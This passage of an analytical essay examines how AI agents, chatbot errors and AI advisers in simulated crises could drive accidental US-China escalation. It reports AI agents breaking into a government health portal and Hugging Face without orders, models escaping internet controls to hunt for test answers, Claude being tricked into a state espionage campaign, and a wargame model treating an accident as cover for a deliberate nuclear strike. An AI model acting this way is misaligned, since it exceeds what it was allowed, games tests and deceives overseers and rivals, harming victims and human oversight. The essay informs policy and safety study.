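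The United States could also escalate without believing that a nuclear attack is imminent. American plans for a nuclear war include destroying enemy missiles before launch and shooting down the rest, and both tasks depend on sensors and communications. If China began to disable these systems, American leaders might fear losing this option and act while they still had it. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". In a preface added after publication, he stressed that he does not think the United States could deprive China of its ability to retaliate. He worries that leaders might cling to the option because they do not understand how badly it would work.

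An American attack on a Chinese network could be just as easy to misread. American hackers might disrupt a network to stop conventional missiles but also cut the links to China's nuclear brigades, which Chinese officers could take for an attack on their nuclear forces. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge. Even if China kept it, its military might disperse its mobile nuclear missiles to protect them, and American analysts could mistake that for preparation to launch.

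Unlike a bomb, malicious software can spread beyond its target. An attacker rarely has a complete map of a rival's networks and cannot test the software on the real ones. American operators who aimed only at a conventional network could therefore infect a nuclear one without knowing it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how likely this is in China's case. The United States openly acknowledges that its warning satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear purposes, but Beijing has disclosed much less about its own.

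### What American and Chinese experts concluded together

The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies ran a three-year dialogue on these dangers and published the results in English and Chinese. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, single out four situations for concern:

- A spy enters the core of a rival's NC3, and the rival takes the theft of data as the opening move of a war.
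- A spy enters equipment that supports NC3, such as a shared warning sensor or a power supply, perhaps without knowing of the nuclear connection.
- An attacker disables a shared system for a conventional purpose and damages the rival's nuclear forces, or appears to.
- Officials who suspect a rival and doubt their own defences blame it for a malfunction or a human error.

The last of these can happen without an attack, and the paper predicts that it will become more likely as states build AI into NC3. The paper also warns that a state worried about losing contact with its nuclear forces may prepare in ways that make an accident more dangerous, by letting lower-ranking commanders order a launch or by planning to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles.

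Each side may also misjudge how its own spying looks to the other. The Chinese participants believed American officials understand that China's smaller arsenal is unsuited to a disarming first strike. Chinese hackers might therefore see little danger in exploring American NC3, while American officials would consider it a grave threat. Chinese experts also tend to regard their country as the weaker power in cyberspace, so Beijing could take any American intrusion into its nuclear systems for a deliberate attack. Secrecy makes both errors harder to correct. Cyber and NC3 personnel work separately even within one government, so a cyber operator may not know that a target has a nuclear role.

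No known case of this kind has occurred between the two countries, so these conclusions come from experts reasoning about public information. But experts from both countries agreed on how a crisis could begin, even though they disagreed about remedies, so the scenarios are less likely to reflect only one side's fears.

### Blaming the wrong intruder

In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Washington was expecting trouble from Iraq, so it "assumed" Baghdad was responsible, in the words of the White House official Richard Clarke, whom Acton quotes. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

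States can also exploit such assumptions. Perkovich and colleagues recount that Russian operators took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries, so some victims may have blamed Iran at first. The software that attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics contained details forged to imitate North Korean code, but investigators eventually traced the operation to Russia.

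Several rivals of the United States, including China, Russia and North Korea, have reason to enter its nuclear networks. If technicians found Russian software there during a confrontation with Beijing, officials might have to respond before they knew whose it was. The 1998 investigators had time to find the teenagers, but leaders who feared for their nuclear forces might have much less. Acton notes that leaders could also become more cautious if they know how uncertain it is who is behind an intrusion.

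### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026 it became possible to explain an intrusion as the act of an AI agent that nobody had told to break in. OpenAI had asked one of its agents to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then tried a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it read back.

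The agent did this on 18 June by the American calendar, early on 19 June in Australia. The Australian government heard nothing until 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the message. By Australian dates it was 83. OpenAI did not find the breach until 11 August, so for more than seven weeks nobody at the company could have explained it. OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the following month "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It then emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach after another eight days.

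Australian officials did not detect the breach before the email arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Had analysts found the traces in June, they would have seen an intruder reading program files and checking that it could write to the server. Someone preparing to alter or destroy the portal's data might do the same. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Few analysts would have considered that explanation, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise the probability of an explanation that starts at zero.

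Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intruder in its systems. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent mapped out what it could do and behaved with some caution, as a human spy probably would.

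OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the incident. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI discovered it was behind the attack. The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July. The behaviour that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

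Most of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the events are presented. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The two intrusions were not isolated accidents. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. Agents from its competitor Anthropic had also hacked other organisations' websites.

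### An intrusion that people did order

People deliberately launched the cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and identified it through later investigation, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to enter about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The operators tricked Anthropic's model Claude by falsely presenting the task as defensive testing for a security company, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

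Targets of that campaign and targets of the 2026 agents would both have faced an AI model probing their systems. People with ties to a state had chosen the campaign's targets, while nobody had chosen the agents' targets, but a victim could not reliably tell the difference from its own logs. A victim of the campaign that identified the model but not its users might have blamed the United States, since a Chinese group was using an American product. Anthropic and OpenAI could explain what had happened because they had records of what their models had done and, in OpenAI's case, of the task it had set.

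A military would hold the equivalent records for its own agents, but they would be secret. Suppose an American military agent on a training exercise strayed into a Chinese command network. Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and the best proof would be logs that also reveal how the agent works. If Washington released only some of the logs, Beijing would have good reason to doubt them. The 2026 incidents also make it believable for any government caught spying to claim that an agent went astray. The more often governments make that claim falsely, the less it will help a government that is telling the truth.

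### From a health portal to a military crisis

None of the 2026 incidents was a military clash. Australia is an American ally, the Medicare portal held no personal medical records, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A government in that position has little reason to suspect an attack, so its calm response does not show how Beijing would respond to an American AI agent in one of its command networks.

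The incidents show that an agent can enter a government system without orders, and that its developer may not know for weeks. The same could happen in a military that gives its agents similar freedom. The incidents don't show whether such an agent could get into an isolated, classified network. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an old system, less well protected than the government's current platform for open data. The breach could not start a crisis while it went unnoticed, but an intrusion that the victim discovered at a tense moment and could not explain might.

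An intrusion could be mistaken for an act of war even if its source were correctly identified. If Chinese investigators traced an intrusion during a blockade of Taiwan to an American company's AI agent, they could still wrongly believe that the American government had sent it.

### Why past intrusions have not led to war

States have tolerated a great deal of hacking. Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and Iran did not go to war over it. Washington has accused China of a major intrusion into the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, and Beijing has condemned the American surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. The two governments have retaliated with accusations and prosecutions. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers,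 Beijing suspended a bilateral working group on cybersecurity.

Perkovich and colleagues attribute this restraint to the fact that cyber operations rarely kill anyone and their effects are often temporary. Many also stay secret, so leaders face no public demand for revenge. These reasons would also apply to many accidents involving AI agents, and they make it unlikely that a breach of an ordinary civilian system in calm times would lead to armed conflict between the United States and China.

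The record is much less informative about intrusions into nuclear command systems in wartime. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 serious peacetime intrusions have led to no war, and that each had the same independent chance of causing one. If that chance were above about 1 per cent, the probability of seeing no war would be below 5 per cent, so a statistician could put the risk at no more than about 1 per cent per intrusion. But the United States and China have not fought a war since China acquired nuclear weapons, so there are no wartime intrusions into either side's nuclear command systems from which to calculate a similar limit.

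Acton is mainly concerned with a conventional war that has already begun, in which leaders fear for their nuclear forces and have little time, so his argument does not depend on hacking starting a war between states at peace. Several reasons for restraint would be weaker in such a war. People would already be dying, and an intrusion with temporary effects could matter a great deal if it disabled a warning system for the half hour in which missiles might arrive. Leaders might still hold back, as they often have, because the consequences of being wrong would be so serious.

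## How can a state's own AI mislead its commanders?

A command system can mislead its own commanders even when no one has hacked it. In September 2026, shortly before the United States and China held talks that covered AI, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship.

### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The story first appeared on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

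Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* recounts how CNN's sources explained the error. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the format of a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

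Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it and military aircraft were in the air. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) also cites two sources for the boarding preparations, but Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* cites all four. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the remark about almost starting a war to a different person.

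Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off, and the ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The two kinds of chatbot may differ little. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

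Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to The Times of Israel for its article *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*.

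The central claim is fairly credible because four people agree on it, but CNN did not name them and the public cannot read the intelligence report. Many other outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports add no confirmation.

The remark about a war is one person's judgement. A similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, did not lead to fighting. American intelligence wrongly indicated that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo, and Beijing protested angrily. The danger was greater in 2026 because American forces were already at war in the region. If they had boarded the ship that year, Beijing would have seen a deliberate act by armed Americans, with no outward sign that a chatbot's error had caused it.

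### The check that worked

Officials prevented the boarding by reviewing the intelligence behind the finished report. The published accounts do not explain who asked for this review, or why. Every boarding may require one, in which case the same safeguard would protect other ships, or one officer may have had a doubt. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

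The analyst could have caught the error early by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest before anyone else saw it, but either skipped that comparison or missed the error. US officials told CNN that no single set of standards exists for verifying AI-generated information and that different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Whether an analyst has to show the evidence behind an AI's answer may therefore depend on the office.

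Once the report was in circulation, each reader could assume that someone earlier had checked it. That probably changed as the operation approached, because officials had to consider what would happen if the report was wrong. Officials can also reconsider a boarding after ordering it, because a cargo ship moves slowly and aircraft, unlike missiles, can turn back.

### From a guess to a finished report

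A language model generates its answer one piece of text at a time, selecting pieces that are likely to follow the question and the text so far. Training on large amounts of text makes many of the model's statements true, but the model can produce false ones just as fluently. Engineers call these confident false statements hallucinations.

Suppose a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, carbon fibre and high-strength steel tubes. All have civilian uses, but they can also go into centrifuges that enrich uranium. An analyst who asks an AI model whether the cargo could belong to a nuclear program is already pointing the model towards an answer. Models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. The model might then write that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts when the documents show only that it could be.

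Accounts of the real case differ on what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive reports that the chatbot made up a conclusion, while most others report that it misidentified the cargo. An analyst can catch an invented item by looking for it in the manifest. But if the item is listed and the model got its purpose wrong, the same search will seem to confirm the model's answer, and only someone who knows what the equipment is for will see the mistake.

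The second use of AI made the error harder to notice. Officials might have asked what the analysis was based on if it had been presented as a chatbot's answer. But they received it in a format they were used to trusting, which, as Schuler observes, apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A polished report used to be some evidence that a person had spent hours with the material. A language model can produce the same polish in seconds, so polish is no longer much evidence of the work behind a report.

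The ship report lacked visible provenance, a record of where each claim came from and how someone reached it. Without provenance, copies of one mistake can also look like independent confirmation. A second headquarters might repeat the claim in its daily summary, and an analyst at a third would then treat the two documents as separate evidence, although both go back to the same chatbot. Software can make the same mistake. Defense One reports that Maven cross-references public and classified information to identify potential targets. If a false report entered one of the databases it uses, Maven could count that report as support for its next suggestion.

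A Chinese headquarters using a language model could make the same sequence of errors, because the model could misread a shipping notice or a news story about an American exercise as easily as a manifest.

### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The analyst who circulated the ship report may have shown this bias, although the published accounts do not reveal what the analyst thought of the chatbot's answer. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and one said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

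Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model unfit for autonomous weapons is also unfit for decision support. The journalist Karen Hao relayed her reasoning on the radio programme Science Friday, saying that people assume a computer that has analysed so much data must be right, so a human who briefly looks over a list of targets does not provide "a legitimate check". If Khlaaf is right, a human commander's formal authority offers much less protection than governments suggest when they promise human control.

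Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more complicated pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with members of the public in several countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then receive a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded. They measured the advice's influence by comparing the first and second answers.

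The least experienced participants were slightly averse to advice from AI. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about the technology and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI tools could leave analysts more prone to automation bias than no introduction, and that deeper training might help. Task difficulty, participants' general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also made a difference.

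However, the participants were not military officers, and nobody would die if they chose wrongly. Officers have training and legal duties that might make them more careful, but they also work while tired and under pressure from superiors. The advice in the experiment was a simple identification, while a chatbot can give several paragraphs of reasons, which may be more persuasive. Unlike simulated crises, which test what advice an AI gives, the experiment tested whether people follow advice.

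### Less time to check

Some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI is pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster. One source warned that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

Claude, Anthropic's model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes to compare one suggestion with the original images and reports, 1,000 suggestions would take 333 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for about 42 people. A large military could find 42 reviewers, but it would have to plan for them. Ten reviewers in the same shift would have less than five minutes for each suggestion.

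A reviewer who is short of time will tend to check the outputs that look odd, and may miss fluent errors such as the ship report because they look normal. Time pressure and automation bias reinforce each other, because a lack of time gives an analyst who already tends to trust the machine a good excuse not to check.

Hegseth's January strategy adds to this pressure by treating slowness as the greater risk. That can be reasonable in a war, because a correct report is useless once the target has moved. The argument is weaker for a Chinese merchant ship outside the fighting. The Navy could have let the ship sail on for another day and kept it in view while analysts checked the report.

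### When most alarms are false

A system can be highly accurate and still be wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. This happens when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that an AI system screens 10,000 ships, of which 10 carry illicit cargo. It detects 99 per cent of the illicit cargoes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ships:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

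The system raises about 110 alarms, of which only 9 per cent are true. An officer told that the system is "99 per cent accurate" might assume that a flagged ship is almost certainly guilty, when the odds are about ten to one that it is innocent.

A human reviewer can improve on this. Suppose a careful reviewer keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones. A second reviewer, who tends to defer to the machine, also keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms but rejects only 30 per cent of the false ones.

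| Who decides | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| AI and careful reviewer | 9.4 | 10.0 | 48% |
| AI and deferential reviewer | 9.4 | 69.9 | 12% |

Both arrangements have a human in the loop and would look the same on an organisation chart, but the navy with the deferential reviewer would board about 70 innocent ships and the navy with the careful reviewer about 10. Even after careful review, slightly more than half of the boardings would be mistakes, so a commander would still want further evidence before boarding a rival's ship.

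Screening more ships does not help, because careful reviewers start deferring to the AI when they have less time for each alarm. If AI let the same staff screen 100,000 ships with the same share of smugglers, they would face about 1,100 alarms. With 40 working hours for reviews, they could have spent 22 minutes on each of the original 110 alarms, but would now have about two.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the ships checked that carry illicit cargo. If a reliable tip narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in ten carried such cargo, about 92 per cent of the alarms would be true. CNN's sources did not explain why the analyst was looking at this ship, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the real one. The error rates here are invented for illustration. A real chatbot has no fixed rate of false alarms, because its answers vary with the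 wording of the question and the documents it receives, so its reliability is harder to state than a radar's.

### The false alarms of the Cold War

In three well-known cases decades before the ship report, American and Soviet officers received false warnings of missile attacks from their own computer systems.

| Date | What failed | What officers saw | What stopped the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live American warning system | A large missile attack | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches |
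| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip inserted false missile counts into American warning messages | Changing counts that differed between headquarters | The counts made no sense, and the sensors had detected no attack |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches | Five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, and ground radars later detected nothing |

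As in the ship case, forces were moving before anyone had established whether the threat was real. In 1979 American fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. These were precautions, but a rival who saw them and didn't know the reason could have mistaken them for preparations to attack.

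The two American alarms began in computers that processed and passed on the warnings. The satellites and radars were working normally, so officers could bypass the faulty computers and check what the sensors had recorded. The officials who stopped the boarding did much the same by going back to the underlying intelligence. This kind of independent check works only if staff can still reach the original data and have time to look at it.

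Petrov had a harder task because the sensor was wrong and the ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and might have faults. He therefore thought the warning was much more likely to come from a malfunction than from a real attack. He was right, but his judgement rested on an assumption about American plans. An officer who expected a small surprise strike on the Soviet leadership could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same warning.

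The errors of 1980 looked like errors, but the false attack of 1979 was more convincing because it was designed to resemble a real one. In that respect, it is the most similar of the three to the ship report. A language model could also supply an argument for its warning, which none of the older systems did. If Petrov's screen had also shown a fluent paragraph explaining why Washington might open an attack with only five missiles, he might have found it harder to trust his own reasoning.

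Officers caught all three alarms, but three successes are weak evidence that such checks are reliable. If each check had a 30 per cent chance of failing, all three would still succeed about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

### Using AI to catch mistakes

People also make deadly mistakes with intelligence, and AI might prevent some of them. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that more than 170 people died, most of them students, and cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Some critics of the air campaign blamed targeting errors on overreliance on AI.

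In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed human error. They said officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts missed public information about the school or did not add it to the targeting database. Semafor argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the current system, in which thousands of people build target lists.

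The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, which still classified the building as a naval facility. A program with access to both could have shown the analyst's note to whoever approved the target.

The argument is appealing but untested on this case, and the campaign already used AI. Maven was suggesting targets at great speed, and the outdated entry still went uncorrected. A model that relies on a database repeats its errors unless someone connects the model to newer information and asks it to look for conflicts. The failure at Minab therefore supports using AI to check targets more than using it to find them faster.

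AI has advantages as a checker. It can compare thousands of old target entries with new satellite images every night, which no human staff could do. For a document like the ship report, a second program could search the sources for a passage supporting each sentence and mark any sentence without one. Before any aircraft took off, an officer would then see that the nuclear claim rested on a chatbot's inference. The checker would make errors too, but an officer could look at the marked sentences instead of rereading everything.

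A second system helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the navy in the example of the 10,000 ships acts only when two systems, each with the same error rates as before, both flag a ship. If their errors are independent, they both flag about 9.8 guilty ships and only one innocent one, so 91 per cent of the alarms are true. If both systems use the same model and the same faulty records, they may flag the same innocent ships, and the share stays at 9 per cent. Most real pairs would fall between these two cases. A military could find out where by giving both systems old reports with known errors and counting how many errors both miss.

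## What do simulated crises show about AI advice and escalation?

The chatbot in the ship case gave officers a false fact. An AI adviser with correct facts could still recommend a reckless response, such as a nuclear threat over a sunken patrol boat. Serious crises are uncommon and governments keep such advice secret, so researchers can rarely study it in real crises. Instead, they place language models in simulated crises and record the models' choices.

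### How a simulation works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation design that other researchers have since reused. Eight copies of one language model each run an invented nation with its own history and goals. The simulation opens with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy writes its private reasoning and picks up to three actions from a list of 27, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and it can also send messages. A separate model summarises the consequences, and the summary becomes part of the next day's instructions.

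The researchers then convert the actions into an escalation score. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design, gives the range as −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. On this scale, 30 peace moves would offset one nuclear strike. A high average can therefore come from many small provocations or one extreme action, so the researchers also count each type of action.

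Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same crisis can produce a blockade in one run and a summit in the next, so researchers repeat each simulation, often ten times, and compare the averages. They run two models through the same scenario to test whether the choice of model matters, and give one model two sets of instructions to test the effect of wording. They need people to play the same game to find out whether AI is more aggressive than officials would be.

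### Models and human experts

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without an incident. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The game had no human players, so the results do not show whether officials would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human teams with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The researchers recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new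 AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, and the teams planned what to do next. The researchers also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate similar teams in 80 games per set-up.

The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9, so the newer models were not closer to the experts on this measure. "About as often" means there was no statistically significant difference, which is a more likely result with a small sample. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets.

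Some of the models' failures had little to do with aggression. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, even when instructed to debate, so they seldom raised the objections that partly make a human team valuable. Describing every adviser as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" also made no significant difference to the models' choices.

The human games also give some evidence about how people respond when a machine causes a clash. Neither the weapon's stated accuracy nor the crew's training significantly affected the teams' choices, but teams responded differently depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo. However, these players were on the side that used the weapon, and they knew it had not performed as intended. Whether Chinese officials would believe that explanation matters more for accidental escalation, and the game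 did not test it.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) extends the comparison with humans to six models, including Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, in another Taiwan simulation. In its list of American moves, both the human players and Qwen proposed a summit. For economic pressure, the humans chose sanctions on Communist Party members, while xAI's Grok chose a 50 per cent cut in semiconductor technology exports.

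### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 games: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each led an invented nuclear power based loosely on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities.

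Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The figure may overstate actual use, because it seems to cover every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the higher levels are threats. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The most conciliatory action they took, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 per cent of choices.

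GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline (17 per cent) and in all eight that ended on a fixed turn. These samples are small, and the deadline games also had different storylines from the open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

He also built accidents into the game. Once a model's action reached the nuclear levels, which start with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing the action with a more severe one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes and described them as "strictly limited".

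A model could tell its rival about an accident in a public statement, but it could also exploit the rival's uncertainty. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move, a calculation that human leaders could also make.

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that conceded would usually have lost ground under these rules, so the scoring may explain the absence of concessions as much as the models' own tendencies do.

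### American and Chinese models on the same questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests and includes four Chinese models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE and Zhipu's GLM. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, and at Scale AI, which develops AI systems for the US government. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The team varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, then put each resulting question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

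Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. The models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and recommendations of either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

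| Model | Developer's country | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | United States | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
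| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of the escalation questions. DeepSeek and GLM recommended nuclear threats most often and were also the least consistent, but ERNIE, another Chinese model, was the least escalatory. Jensen and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the differences to a model's country of origin. The models also differ in size, release date and safety training. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

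When a model's advice is inconsistent, an officer at a headquarters could ask the same question several times and show the commander only the answer that supports what the officer already wanted to do. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

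The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, with China slightly below the United Kingdom. These differences may reflect countries' different nuclear strategies rather than bias. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. An American analyst who asks such a model what Beijing will do may therefore get a summary of published Chinese policy, which could differ from what Beijing does in a particular crisis.

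All the questions were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A Chinese officer would presumably ask in Chinese, so DeepSeek's English answers may differ from the advice that officer would receive.

### Can instructions make a model more restrained?

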